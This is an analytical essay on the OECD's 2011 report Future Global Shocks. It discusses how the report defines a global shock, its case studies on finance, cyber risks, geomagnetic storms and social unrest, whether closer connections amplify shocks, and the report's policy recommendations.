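# The OECD report "Future Global Shocks: Improving Risk Governance" (2011)

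## Where the report came from and what it calls a global shock

*Future Global Shocks: Improving Risk Governance* is a 2011 report on sudden events, such as pandemics and financial crises, that cause damage across continents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that studies economic and social policy for its member countries, published it. The OECD was founded in 1961 and had 34 members at the time, most of them rich countries. The report focuses on how disruption spreads to distant places through airlines, banks, supply chains and computer networks, more than on any single hazard. It predicts that such events will become more frequent as the world economy grows more connected, and advises governments and companies on how to prepare.

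### The project of 2009 to 2011

The report came from the OECD's International Futures Programme, a unit for long-range studies. According to the OECD's *International Futures Programme (IFP) publications and studies*, the OECD created the programme in 1990, building on forward-looking work that began in the late 1970s. It studied subjects ranging from the future of air transport to that of families. Between 2000 and 2002 it also ran a project on systemic risks, where trouble in one part of a system could spread until the whole system stops working. That project led to the OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century*. The project's steering group brought together 19 government departments, seven companies and three international organisations.

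*OECD, Future Global Shocks*, a review in the journal *Cadmus* by Michael Marien, a fellow of the World Academy of Art and Science, traces the project to 2009 and to a decade of earlier research on risk management. The financial crisis of 2008 prompted the project. The report's opening, reprinted at length in beSpacific's *Global shocks to become more frequent, says OECD*, states that leaders now knew another such shock could endanger economic recovery, social cohesion and even political stability. Large public debts and volatile commodity prices were visible signs of weakness, while the ties between supply chains, technical systems and investments were harder to see. The H1N1 influenza pandemic broke out in the same year as the OECD's first consultations and probably increased interest in the project, but the report names the financial crisis as the motive.

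Michael Oborne, who chaired the programme and had by then retired as its director, wrote the foreword. Pierre-Alain Schieb headed the OECD's futures projects and did the preparatory work for this one, according to his biography at the European Forum Alpbach. The sponsor was the Global Risk Center of Oliver Wyman, a management consultancy. The firm's notice of the report, also titled *Future Global Shocks*, moves quickly to the questions that companies should ask about their own supply chains. Oliver Wyman sells advice on risk, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but that does not count against the argument.

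Much of the analysis came from five case studies by outside authors:

- Harvey Rubin of the University of Pennsylvania wrote on pandemics. Manufacturing Chemist's *Global action needed to tackle pandemics* (2011) covered his paper in January 2011, five months before the main report.
- CENTRA Technology's *Geomagnetic Storms* (2011) deals with disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that eruptions on the Sun cause. The company wrote it on behalf of the US Department of Homeland Security.
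- Peter Sommer and Ian Brown wrote on cyber risks, and Stefan Thurner on financial crises. Both papers appear in the bibliography of Koinonia House's *Global Threats*, a religious commentary on the report.
- Jovanović, Renn and Schröter's *Social Unrest* (2012) completed the set.

A background paper, *Anticipating Extreme Events*, supplied concepts and examples. The blog post *OECD Report* (2011) lists it with the case studies, but neither the post nor Marien names the paper's author.

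The OECD released a 139-page preliminary version of the report on 27 June 2011 and the final version on 4 August, according to its catalogue entry (OECD, 2011). The first of the five chapters defines global shocks and describes the forces that make them more likely. The second presents risk assessments based on the case studies, the third covers maps and computer models of complex systems, and the fourth covers emergency management. The last is about strategy, including international institutions, insurance and the resilience of societies.

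### Three conditions

*Future Global Shocks* defines a global shock as a "rapid onset event with severely disruptive consequences" that cover at least two continents.

"Future Global Shocks" describes the full list of potential global risks as "quite long" and narrows it to the few that begin suddenly and do severe, widespread damage. Most of the excluded risks are ruled out because they develop too slowly. Speed matters in practice because a problem that grows over thirty years leaves time for ordinary legislation, while a sudden one has to be met with the warning systems, stockpiles and emergency plans that already exist. Much of the report's advice concerns these preparations.

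Severe disruption is the loosest of the conditions. The definition contains no figure for deaths, money or duration, so somebody has to judge.

The consequences must reach two continents, but the event itself can happen on one. An earthquake that flattens a capital and brings in foreign rescue teams is a national disaster, and it becomes a global shock only if the damage spreads to another continent. Marien notes in summarising the chapter that most disasters never spread that far.

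An event can meet the third condition in two ways. In its summary of the preliminary version, the OECD distinguishes events that hit the whole world more or less at once, such as a massive asteroid strike, from events that begin locally and spread to distant places. Geomagnetic storms fall somewhere between the two. An eruption on the Sun can disturb the magnetic field around much of the planet within hours, but the harm depends on the power grids and satellites exposed to it.

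"Future Global Shocks" also allows for positive shocks, such as a new technology that provides cheap, clean and renewable energy. This example fits the definition badly. The technology would certainly disrupt countries that live by exporting oil, but power stations take years to build, so it is hard to see the onset as rapid. The poor fit matters little because the rest of the report is about harmful shocks.

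### Four test cases

An asteroid impact meets every part of the report's definition of a global shock. A large enough asteroid would have devastated the planet in 1711 as surely as in 2011, even without airlines or banks to spread the damage. The definition doesn't require a shock to spread through connections, so it is wider than the report's thesis. The claim that closer connections bring more shocks can apply only to shocks that spread through them.

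It is harder to say whether the 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull counts as a global shock. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, later studied the ash cloud. Its figures, as reported by Wired-Gov, are more than 100,000 cancelled flights, around 10 million passengers unable to travel, and a cost to the European Union of 5 to 10 billion euros. Half of the companies with significant problems had not listed the risk in advance. The onset was rapid and the disruption in Europe was severe, but these losses were mostly European. The closure of the airspace must have delayed travellers and cargo on other continents too. The ash cloud probably doesn't qualify if the consequences have to be severe on both continents, which is the natural reading of the definition, but it does if severe harm on one and some harm on another is enough.

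Japan's earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 make a stronger case. Chatham House's *Preparing for High-impact, Low-probability Events* cites a World Bank figure that global industrial production fell by 1.1% in April 2011, and an HSBC analysis that found clear disruption of supply chains around the world. Open Markets Institute's *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* denies that either the Japanese earthquake or the Icelandic eruption was a systemic disruption of supply chains, because neither caused widespread shortages, but that is a narrower test than the OECD's. The OECD's word "severely" is also open to interpretation, since a drop of about 1% in a month is a small share of the world's output but still a very large sum of money. The earthquake looks like a global shock, though a mild one outside Japan.

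Climate change is not a global shock under the report's definition because it has no sudden onset, though its consequences are severe and reach every continent. Its effects can be global shocks, as the failed Russian wheat harvest of 2010 was. Drought and wildfires that summer destroyed about a fifth of the crop, and the government stopped exports. According to Harris's (2011) account of the report in the London newspaper *City AM*, this and floods in other producing countries drove up food prices, and riots followed elsewhere in the world. A warmer climate makes such droughts more likely.

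### Where the boundaries give odd results

The same thing happens with other slow problems. Insurance Journal's *Serial Shocks Forcing World to ‘Think Long’* (2011), written in the week of the report's release, mentions respondents who ranked resource competition, demographics, income inequality and climate change among their biggest worries over 25 years, though none of these begins suddenly. *Future Global Shocks* does not apply the condition of sudden onset strictly either. It warns that new antibiotics are "desperately needed" against resistant bacteria, and resistance builds up over years.

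It is also difficult to say when an event starts. The 2008 crisis had a rapid onset if it began with the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, but a slow one if it began with the preceding years of lending. The same is true of the Russian wheat case, in which months separated the fires from the last of the riots. "Rapid" describes the moment when a slow build-up turns into a sudden crisis, and people can often disagree about which moment that was.

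The two-continent threshold is odd in a different way, because it measures geography in a report about connections. A crisis confined to China, India and Japan would affect more than a third of humanity but only one continent, while one confined to Spain and Morocco would affect two. In practice, a crisis as large as the Asian one would soon reach other continents through trade, so the threshold probably excludes little that matters. It works as a rough test of whether a crisis has spread far from where it began, but a measure of the population or output affected would have been better.

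### Is social unrest a shock?

The OECD seems to have been unsure how to treat social unrest. Its press release, reproduced in Finyear's *Shocks to global economy to become more frequent, says OECD*, lists five major risks, including "socio-economic unrest". Newspapers repeated the number, and Malaysia's The Star put unrest in its headline, *OECD warns of future unrest in the global economy* (2011). But according to the OECD's abstract, the chapter of risk assessments covers only pandemics, financial crises, cyber risks and geomagnetic storms. The abstract of the opening chapter, however, groups political revolutions with earthquakes and volcanoes as events that destabilise supply systems.

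The case study helps explain the wavering. Jovanović and colleagues found that researchers seldom use the term "social unrest" and that most definitions only list the indicators used to measure it. They worked towards their own definition, starting with those indicators and then drawing on the literature on political participation, social movements and collective violence. In their model, unrest escalates in steps, each more severe than the last. They distinguish the triggers that start this process from the drivers, its deeper causes.

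The first step is dissatisfaction, which Jovanović and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. Social norms and values shape both. Rational choice theory explains behaviour by the aims people pursue, and Jovanović and colleagues take five motives from it: stimulation, comfort, status, affection and the confirmation of one's behaviour by others. They say the theory can explain why people decide to act but not how people will express their discontent. This is a serious gap for the OECD's purposes, because the same dissatisfaction may lead to a petition or an armed uprising, and only the uprising could be a global shock.

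The model is based on a comparison of four case histories: the H1N1 outbreak of 2009, the unrest in Greece during the financial crisis, cyber-related risks, and Hurricane Katrina, which struck the southern United States in 2005. They were chosen because they had caused unrest or could have done so. Three of the four fall under the subjects of the project's other case studies, so the research design treats unrest as a result of the other shocks. The riots over food prices fit this pattern. The wider upheaval in North Africa in 2011 also fits, although the Koinonia House commentary lists repressive governments, unemployment and a very young population as causes too. In the model's terms, these long-standing conditions were the drivers, and the price of wheat was at most a trigger.

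But Jovanović and colleagues also insist that causes can run in both directions, so that something harmed by a hazard may become a source of new harm. In their example, a technology pollutes the environment, people eat contaminated food, and the developer then faces lawsuits or the end of the technology. Unrest can follow the same pattern. A debt crisis brings austerity and protest, the protest makes investors doubt that the government can repay, and the crisis deepens.

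Unrest can be a consequence of a shock or a shock itself, depending on the stage it has reached. Dissatisfaction builds too slowly to meet the definition's requirement of rapid onset, but a revolt can break out within days of its trigger, and it can meet the rest of the definition if it topples governments or cuts off exports. The uprisings of 2011 took place in countries across Africa and Asia, whereas the Greek protests, though serious, did not amount to a global shock on their own. Unrest can still count as a shock when another shock caused it, just as a financial crisis can when it follows from a pandemic. Later catalogues of risk have mostly treated unrest as a hazard in its own right. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies did so in *Profile of a Macro-Catastrophe Threat Type ‘Social Unrest’*, which proposes a scale of intensity. PreventionWeb's *Civil Unrest* does too, though it lists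 inflation and food prices among the contributing factors. Jovanović and colleagues were more cautious and described their assessment as preliminary.

### The hazards left out

Marien thought well of the report overall but objected that it focused heavily on four kinds of shock at the expense of a long list of others. He thought it should at least have mentioned some of these, such as a huge volcanic explosion, the detonation of one or more nuclear weapons, and a rapid release of methane into the atmosphere.

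The OECD kept its list short because only a few risks begin suddenly and do severe, widespread damage. That explains why climate change and ageing populations are missing, but Marien's three examples meet these criteria and belong on the list. The report does mention volcanoes and asteroids in passing. The OECD also chose cases from very different systems (the catalogue entry mentions finance, cyberspace, biology and "even the solar system"), which is a sensible way to study how shocks spread, though it is poorly suited to finding the most likely or worst ones. Marien's objection is right about the list but does less damage to the argument about connections. The report could have answered it with a page naming the other hazards that fit the definition and explaining why they weren't studied.

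## Whether closer connections make shocks larger and more frequent

The OECD's argument that global shocks will become more common and more harmful runs roughly as follows:

1. Five things have grown: mobility, the interdependence of production and infrastructure, concentration in hubs, urbanisation, and herd behaviour in organisations.
2. Because of this growth, trouble in one place reaches other places faster and does more damage there.
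3. More local events will therefore turn into global shocks.
4. Each global shock will also do more harm.

Marien lists these five drivers in his review. Mobility covers the movement of people, money and information. In the SARS outbreak that began in 2002, travellers caught the virus in Hong Kong and flew home with it. Interdependence means that factories, ports and power stations need one another's output to keep working. Hubs are parts of a network, such as large airports or banks, that unusually many other parts depend on. Urbanisation puts more people and property in the path of a single event. Herd behaviour leads many organisations to make the same mistake, as when the big banks of the 2000s all overvalued investments built on risky American mortgages.

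Only the first three drivers are connections. An earthquake under a city of twenty million would do more harm than one under a small town even if the city had no outside trade, and banks that copy one another can fail together without having lent to one another.

### Frequency and damage

The OECD's press release, in the copy at Finyear, claims that shocks will be more frequent and will cause more hardship. The report's opening chapter, in the OECD abstract, describes extreme events as "poised to occur with greater frequency". The claims about frequency and hardship need different evidence. The number of global shocks in a decade depends on how many triggers occur and what share of them spread. Closer connections don't make earthquakes or solar eruptions more common, so for natural hazards they can only change the share that spread. They might also make triggers such as financial crises and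 computer failures more common. The two claims overlap because a global shock must by definition be severe, so if connections increase the damage, some events that once fell short will now count.

The evidence that shocks are becoming more frequent is weak. Marien quotes the report's statement that financial crises had grown in number, frequency and severity over two decades, with Japan, Mexico, Russia and Argentina among the examples. But these were national and regional crises, and many would fail the two-continent test. The influenza figures also give little support. Pandemics have come every 25 to 30 years on average over three centuries, while travel went from sailing ships to jets. An average can hide a trend, but if mobility had a large effect on how often pandemics occur, one would expect the report to show the intervals getting shorter. Faster travel may mainly have changed how quickly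 pandemics spread.

### Finance: how a small fall becomes a crash

*Systemic Financial Risk*, Thurner's case study on finance for the project, uses a computer simulation of traders to show how too much borrowing can bring down a market. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) sets out a model of this kind in full.

The market in the 2009 model has one asset in fixed supply. Some traders buy and sell almost at random, and their trading tends to bring the price *p* back towards a fundamental value *V*. Investment funds buy only when the asset is underpriced, meaning the gap *m* = *V* − *p* is positive. A fund with wealth *W* holds an amount of the asset worth *βmW*, where *β* measures how aggressive the fund is. If its own money isn't enough, the fund borrows from a bank, which limits the fund's leverage (the value of its holding divided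 by its wealth).

Suppose a fund has 10 of its own money and has borrowed 90, so it holds 100 of the asset and is at its leverage limit of 10. If the price falls by 1%, the holding is worth 99, the debt is still 90, and the fund's wealth drops to 9. Its leverage is now 11. To return to 10, it must cut its holding to 90, so a loss of 1 forces it to sell 9 of the asset and repay the bank. This sale pushes the price down further, which forces every other fund near its limit to sell too.

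Funds below the leverage limit instead steady the market by buying when the price falls. When Thurner and colleagues ran the model without borrowing, price changes stayed close to a normal distribution, or bell curve. With a leverage limit of 10, large falls were far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The changes in random demand that set off crashes were typically nothing unusual. The OECD took up this point, warning that "small random events, which are harmless in situations of moderate leverage," can start a downward spiral when leverage is massive, as quoted in City A.M.'s *OECD predicts more shocks to economy*.

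In quiet times, the funds that borrow most earn most and attract more investors, so average leverage gradually rises until a crash wipes out the most aggressive funds. Thurner and colleagues also tested a rule that banks lower their leverage limits when prices become volatile. The rule is prudent for one bank lending to one fund, but when every bank followed it, defaults rose when maximum leverage was between 7 and 15, because all the funds had to sell at the worst moment.

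The model is good evidence that heavy borrowing causes crashes, but much weaker evidence about the effects of closer connections. Its funds have no debts to one another, its bank can absorb any loss, and the model includes no countries. The funds bring one another down because they own the same asset and face the same limit on borrowing. Of the drivers the OECD lists, this is closest to herd behaviour. The result also depends on forced sales. Thurner and colleagues point out that the feedback would disappear if funds never sold into a falling market and the bank kept the asset when a fund failed.

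Thurner and colleagues note that leverage had moved up and down in long cycles over the previous thirty years, so the model would lead one to expect crises in waves rather than a steady rise in their frequency. The case study extends the findings from a market with one asset to whole nations, which is a big step. *Systemic Financial Risk* recommends, among other things, that central banks monitor each institution's leverage and find out who holds whose debt. Without such data, nobody could say how close the real system was to the danger zone.

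### Cyber risks: single failures and combined ones

Sommer and Brown (2011), in *Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk*, asked whether computer failures could be as devastating as a large pandemic or the banking crisis. They concluded that "very few single cyber-related events" could cause a global shock. One example is a successful attack on a basic Internet protocol, such as the Border Gateway Protocol, which Internet providers use to work out where to send traffic. Another is a solar flare large enough to destroy satellites, mobile phone stations and switches. They expected most other incidents to be fairly local and short.

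A prolonged cyberattack needs weaknesses that defenders don't know about, and new ones as defenders fix the first. The attackers must also study their targets and hide their tracks. Many important systems aren't connected to the Internet, so most attacks can't reach them, though a careless manager or a disloyal employee can still compromise them.

Sommer and Brown worried more about computer networks failing during some other disaster, when they may become overloaded and crash just as rescuers need them. Business Record's *'Future shocks' from afar* carried a Reuters account of this finding that opened with the more dramatic claim that computer attacks could now cause global catastrophe, but kept the condition that another disaster must also happen.

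The main report agrees that a single attack is highly unlikely to become a global shock. But according to Marien's summary, it also says that an attack on about 5% of highly connected sites could make the Internet collapse into small, unconnected islands, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

The figure probably goes back to *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (2000), a paper in *Nature* by the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási. They deleted points from maps of the Internet and the World Wide Web. Deleting points at random did little harm, because most points have few links. When they deleted the best-connected points first, the maps broke into separate pieces after losing a few per cent of their points.

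John Doyle and colleagues challenged this picture in *The "Robust Yet Fragile" Nature of the Internet* (2005). The number of links at each point doesn't reveal where the hubs are. A router, the machine that passes on Internet traffic, can handle many slow links or a few fast ones. The routers with the most links therefore tend to sit at the edge of the network, where they serve homes and offices. Losing one cuts off its customers, but the core keeps working. Doyle and colleagues saw more danger in the protocols the whole network shares, which fits Sommer and Brown's first example.

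Five per cent is also a large number of sites. In 2011 the Internet consisted of more than 30,000 separately run networks, so if "sites" means these networks, an attacker would have to disable over 1,500 of them at about the same time. This is very unlikely, given how hard Sommer and Brown say it is to sustain an attack. The 5% figure describes the effect of deleting points from a map, and the OECD should have presented it that way.

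The outage of 19 July 2024 tests Sommer and Brown's conclusion. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty software update to its customers' computers and withdrew it within an hour and a half. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters on several continents lost the use of their systems. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover.

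Sommer and Brown were right that most such disruption would be short, but this outage was not local. A supplier's mistake caused it, without an attack, a solar flare or a second disaster. They had complained that software companies release products without proper testing, but did not include a supplier's mistake in their examples of a catastrophic single event. The outage probably falls short of a global shock, because most services returned within days. It supports the OECD's worry about hubs, since so many organisations had given one company's software deep access to their machines. A fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia had a similar effect in October 2025, disrupting websites and apps in many countries for much of a day.

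### Geomagnetic storms: a constant threat to a growing grid

An eruption on the Sun can throw out a cloud of charged gas and magnetic field. According to CENTRA Technology, such a cloud usually takes two or three days to reach the Earth, though the one in 1859 took less than 18 hours. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a changing magnetic field creates an electric field at the ground. The electric field drives currents through long conductors such as pipelines, undersea cables and power lines.

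Power grids are connected to the ground at their transformers, so the current can enter through one transformer and leave through another. This current changes slowly, whereas transformers are built for current that reverses direction many times a second. The extra current can overheat them and also makes them draw on the reserves the grid needs to hold its voltage steady. If the voltage collapses, the failure can spread from one part of the grid to the next.

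Longer power lines pick up more current during a solar storm. Higher-voltage lines also have less resistance, with a 765-kilovolt line having about a tenth of the resistance of a 115-kilovolt line. Marien reports that the length of high-voltage lines in North America had grown nearly tenfold since the 1950s. Of the evidence in the three case studies, this most clearly supports the claim that closer connections make shocks more damaging, since a storm like the one that disturbed telegraph offices in 1859 could now leave whole regions without power. It doesn't support the claim that shocks become more frequent, because power lines don't affect how often solar storms occur.

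Scientists measure the strength of a geomagnetic storm by how far it depresses the Earth's magnetic field, in nanoteslas (nT), with more negative numbers for stronger storms. CENTRA gives −1,760 nT for the 1859 storm, known as the Carrington Event, and −640 nT for the storm of March 1989, which knocked out Quebec's grid in little more than a minute and left most of the province without power for nine hours. In *The 1859 Space Weather Event Revisited* (2013), Edward Cliver and William Dietrich preferred about −900 nT for 1859, which narrows the gap between the two storms.

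CENTRA called the state of the art "inchoate" and wrote that a true risk assessment wasn't possible without a valid estimate of how often storms occur. Its own estimates conflict. One table, which extrapolates from measurements between 1958 and 2007, implies that a storm beyond −1,600 nT occurs about once in 135,000 years, but elsewhere CENTRA puts extreme storms at once in 150 to 500 years. The lower estimate of the 1859 storm's strength would remove much of the conflict, because the same table puts storms beyond −800 nT at about once in 350 years. CENTRA concluded that extreme storms were not a high risk in terms of expected loss (likelihood multiplied by consequences), but that the possible consequences still called for some action.

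The storm of May 2024 reached about −400 nT and was the strongest in two decades. Grid operators had warning, and no major blackout followed. In the middle of the planting season, some American farmers lost the precise satellite positioning that guides their tractors. CENTRA had expected both this kind of disruption to farming and the usefulness of warnings. But the storm was much weaker than that of 1989, so it provides little evidence about the extreme case, in which many large transformers fail at once. Replacements can take a year or more, which is why there is interest in shared reserves.

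### Connections can also absorb shocks

Quebec's connections helped it recover from the 1989 blackout. New Brunswick and Ontario sent emergency power, and as the grid came back it also received electricity from New England and New York. An isolated province would have had to wait for its own equipment to return to service. Similarly, the links between banks or within supply chains that can transmit a loss can also spread it thinly enough for everyone to survive.

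An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Four banks each have capital of 5, the most a bank can lose before it fails. One fails, owing the others more than it can pay.

| Shortfall | Banks lend only in pairs | All banks lend to one another |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | One more bank fails | No more banks fail |
| 18 | One more bank fails | All three remaining banks fail |

If four banks, each with capital of 5, lend only in pairs, a failed bank's partner bears the whole shortfall. A shortfall of either 12 or 18 exceeds the partner's capital, so the partner fails too, but the other pair is unaffected. If all four banks lend to one another and the survivors share the loss equally, a shortfall of 12 costs each survivor 4, which it can bear. A shortfall of 18 exceeds the survivors' combined capital of 15. It costs each of them 6, and all three fail.

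In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found the same pattern in a general model, where dense connections make a banking system more resilient to small shocks but more vulnerable to large ones.

This changes how to read the OECD's claim about frequency. Suppose three shortfalls of 12 occur for every one of 18. With sharing in pairs, each of the four shortfalls causes one more bank to fail. With full sharing, the three smaller ones cause no further failures, but the fourth brings down the whole system, which was impossible with pairs. Since the OECD counts only the largest events, it could be right that connections make global shocks more frequent, even while they make smaller crises less frequent.

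The forced sales Thurner describes increase the losses. If they cost each surviving bank another 1.5, fully sharing a shortfall of 12 among the three banks means each loses 5.5 instead of 4, and all three fail when they would otherwise have survived.

The mask trade in 2020 shows both effects. According to the OECD's *The Face Mask Global Value Chain in the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2020), China made about half of the world's masks before the pandemic. The virus struck China first, so it needed its own output and also bought masks abroad. Other governments later restricted exports. The OECD had feared this result of concentration in a hub. But Chinese factories also raised production from about 20 million masks a day to more than 100 million by the end of February, and much of the world then depended on their exports. A country meeting such a surge alone would have needed factories that stood mostly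 idle in normal years.

The OECD's *Shocks in a highly interlinked global economy* (2024) used the organisation's METRO trade model to simulate losses of output at home and abroad. In the simulations, domestic shocks generally did more harm than foreign ones, and links between economies tended to dampen foreign shocks. Several shocks together could still hit particular industries hard, especially in manufacturing. These results are evidence against the claim that connections usually amplify damage. The evidence is weaker for the first weeks of a crisis, because buyers in models of this kind can switch suppliers, but a real factory that lacks one specialised part may have to stop until somebody else can make it.

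The day after the report's release, the economist Dan Ikenson of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, told City A.M. that the benefits of globalisation heavily outweigh any risks, because open economies grow faster. This is a good argument against cutting connections, but it doesn't answer the OECD's prediction, because faster growth doesn't show that shocks are smaller. Later OECD figures support the argument. In its *Supply Chain Resilience Review* of 2025, the OECD modelled the effects of countries bringing production home and found that global trade falls by more than 18% and output by more than 5%. Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns* adds that output falls by more than 10% in some large economies, including Canada and the United Kingdom, and that no country in the model gains.

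The OECD found that bringing production home did not consistently make supply chains more resilient, since a country that makes everything itself is more exposed to its own floods, strikes and epidemics. However, about 30% of world exports depend too heavily on a few trading partners, and imports have become more concentrated, almost entirely because of countries outside the OECD. For most goods, a buyer with suppliers in several countries is safer than one with a single supplier, whether at home or abroad.

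## What the report advised governments to do

The OECD's press release, in the copy at Finyear, gave policy makers five recommendations:

- collect and share more data, and use a variety of simulation models;
- spend more on surveillance and early warning;
- coordinate internationally to stop threats before they spread;
- cooperate on diversity in critical systems, and create incentives for it;
- build partnerships with companies and other groups, including joint stress tests and drills.

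The report covers the recommendations in roughly the order a shock would unfold, starting with work governments can do years in advance. The release doesn't rank them.

### Maps, models and stress tests

Preparation starts with a map of how the parts of a system depend on one another. Marien mentions physical maps, conceptual maps and process maps. A physical map of a power grid would show its lines and transformers, while a process map might show the steps in getting oxygen to a hospital. Risk managers can use such maps to find hubs and see where many organisations rely on a single supplier. A model adds rules for how each part behaves, so analysts can simulate closing a port or a bank and see what else stops.

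The OECD admitted that such maps and models are "rarely available" and that no single approach to modelling suits every system. A model of influenza needs passenger numbers and infection rates, whereas Thurner's model of forced sales needs data on how much each fund has borrowed. The OECD therefore wanted several kinds of model, with global coverage. It also asked for steady government support, because systems change and a map of the debts between banks soon goes out of date. According to the OECD abstract, even with better data, the models would need continued refinement before they could guide effective policies.

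The OECD also recommended periodic "wild-card" stress tests of the models' basic assumptions. Before 2008, many models of American mortgage investments assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. A wild-card test would have shown the losses if they did, however unlikely the modellers thought that was. Testers still have to pick the right assumption to doubt, which is hard when a whole profession shares it.

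Getting the data may be harder than building the models. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and a company that reveals its weak points may help competitors or alarm investors. Governments also have a reason for secrecy, because attackers could use a map of the hubs whose loss would do the most damage to choose targets. The report, as quoted in Professional Security Magazine's *Shocks Report*, welcomes a "heightened role for security agencies" in designing more resilient systems. This is in tension with the advice to share data, because such agencies tend to classify what they learn.

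Finance has made some progress. When Lehman Brothers failed, regulators struggled to work out who was exposed to it, partly because databases used different names for the same company. The G20 group of large economies backed a global system of identity codes in 2011, and more than two million companies and other organisations now have one. The codes spread largely because regulators could require them from firms that traded certain financial contracts, so appeals to share data voluntarily are unlikely to do as well.

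### Early warning and its weak links

The report describes several warning systems that already existed. The International Energy Agency (IEA) monitors oil production and consumption, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization issues food security alerts, and the World Meteorological Organization runs the World Weather Watch. For disease, the World Health Organization (WHO) has a network of influenza laboratories, and Canada's public health agency sponsors the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which scans news reports for signs of outbreaks.

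The oil system is the strongest of these because it combines warnings with a reserve. IEA members that are net importers must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. On 23 June 2011, four days before the OECD released the preliminary version of its report, the members agreed to release 60 million barrels to make up for lost Libyan output. A disease network can give equally good warning, but there is no vaccine against a new virus when the warning comes.

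The OECD said that disease surveillance in many developing countries could not provide early warning, and called this weakness a "global concern". If cases of a new disease double every five days, noticing it 30 days late means 64 times as many cases. Much of the benefit of a good laboratory goes to people in other countries, so the government that would have to build it has too little reason to.

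Rich countries can be weak links too. Rubin's 2008 statement, *Proposing a New Global Compact for Infectious Diseases*, cited a study of 335 appearances of new infectious diseases between 1940 and 2004. The study found hotspots at lower latitudes, as expected, but also in the north-eastern United States, western Europe, Japan and south-eastern Australia. In May 2019, after managers began to require senior approval for alerts, the Canadian network stopped sending them for more than a year, during which COVID-19 appeared.

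### Response when every country needs help at once

Once a shock is under way, the report sets four requirements for an effective response:

1. Adequate countermeasures must be available. These are medical, technical or financial means of stopping or limiting the shock, such as vaccines or emergency lending.
2. Governments must mobilise large reserves and surge capacity, including energy, food, water and first responders.
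3. The countermeasures and reserves must arrive quickly.
4. They must reach many jurisdictions.

A response can meet some of these requirements and still fail. In 2009 manufacturers produced an effective vaccine against H1N1 influenza, but most of the American supply arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The OECD also attributed some of the gaps to a shortage of trained people.

The report suggests tax incentives and faster patents to encourage the development of new antibiotics, one of the missing countermeasures. These would lower the cost of development, but low sales are at least as large a problem, because doctors rightly reserve new antibiotics for patients whom older ones can't help. Since 2022, England's health service has addressed low sales more directly by paying a fixed yearly fee for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much it uses.

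Countries usually help one another after a disaster. In 1989, Quebec's neighbours could send it electricity because their own grids were still working. The OECD warned that countries can lend far less in a global shock, when many of them are managing their own crises. Ten countries can share one reserve of ventilators if they need it in different years, but not if they all need it in the same week, so reserves for a global shock have to be larger and in place beforehand.

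This applies less to money. By late 2008, the US Federal Reserve had lent foreign central banks more than $500 billion. It could do so in the middle of America's own crisis because it can create dollars, whereas nobody can create trained nurses in the same way.

### Spare capacity, or a society that can cope

The OECD summary of the report recommends diversifying complex systems or giving them redundancy (spare or duplicate capacity) where this is economically feasible, and building society's resilience where it is not. Diversity protects against a fault that all the duplicates share. For example, two data centres running the same faulty software will fail together, even if their owner keeps them apart.

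Societal resilience means that people and firms can keep going while a system is down. The report advised governments to build it by identifying vulnerable groups, helping businesses write contingency plans, communicating better about risks and encouraging people to organise themselves. Such measures help with many kinds of shock, though contingency plans are less useful when a power cut lasts more than a few days.

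"Economically feasible" does not specify who would pay. This matters for extra-high-voltage transformers, which connect the largest power lines to the rest of the grid. CENTRA Technology listed a scarcity of surplus transformers among the international consequences of an extreme solar storm, and called for cooperation on the bottlenecks in replacing them. Manufacturers usually build each one to order. According to Discount PDH's *Large Power Transformers*, a training course for engineers, the six American factories operating in 2010 met only about 15% of national demand for large transformers (60 megavolt-amperes and above), and the country probably depended even more on imports for extra-high-voltage ones. After a severe storm, power companies on several continents would be waiting for transformers from the same factories.

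An example with invented numbers shows why a power company might not keep a spare. Keeping one costs 1 million a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that the company will need it. Without it, a blackout would cost the company 20 million in lost sales and its customers 500 million. On average, the spare saves the company 0.2 million a year, which is less than it costs to keep, but it saves the company and its customers 5.2 million combined, which makes it well worth keeping.

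If ten such companies share one spare, each pays 0.1 million a year, which is worthwhile for all of them as long as their transformers fail at different times. If a solar storm destroys a transformer at every company, nine will have no replacement. A shared reserve large enough for the storm would again cost its owners more than it saves them.

CENTRA adds that because the frequency of extreme storms is so uncertain, it is difficult to show that protection is worth the money, especially if it takes funds from preparing for more common risks. American power companies have had a scheme for sharing transformers since 2006, but it obliges them to sell a spare only after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. A government could make spares available after a storm by buying a reserve itself or by letting companies add the cost to electricity bills, and in both cases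 the people who would suffer in the blackout would pay.

Redundancy can also create new weaknesses. CENTRA notes that utilities built extra-high-voltage lines and transformers to make grids more reliable against hazards on the ground, but this equipment is particularly vulnerable to solar storms. Many of the protective measures CENTRA reviewed were changes in how operators run the grid after a warning, and starting with these is probably cheaper than buying a large stock of spares.

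### Insurance

The report calls insurance "a key ingredient of financial resilience" because a payout lets a household or company rebuild without waiting for government aid. According to Swiss Re figures that Marien quotes from the report, natural catastrophes caused losses of US$270 billion worldwide in 2008. Insurance covered less than 20% of this, leaving victims and their governments to bear the rest. The costliest disaster that year was the earthquake in Sichuan, China, where few homes were insured.

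These figures support insuring against national disasters more than insuring against global shocks. An insurer relies on its customers not all claiming at once. Floods in Brazil and an earthquake in Turkey are unrelated, so premiums from one place can pay for losses in the other. A global shock leads many customers to claim at the same time and may also reduce the value of the investments that would pay for those claims. Insurers therefore often limit or exclude cover for pandemics, and governments end up bearing the largest losses.

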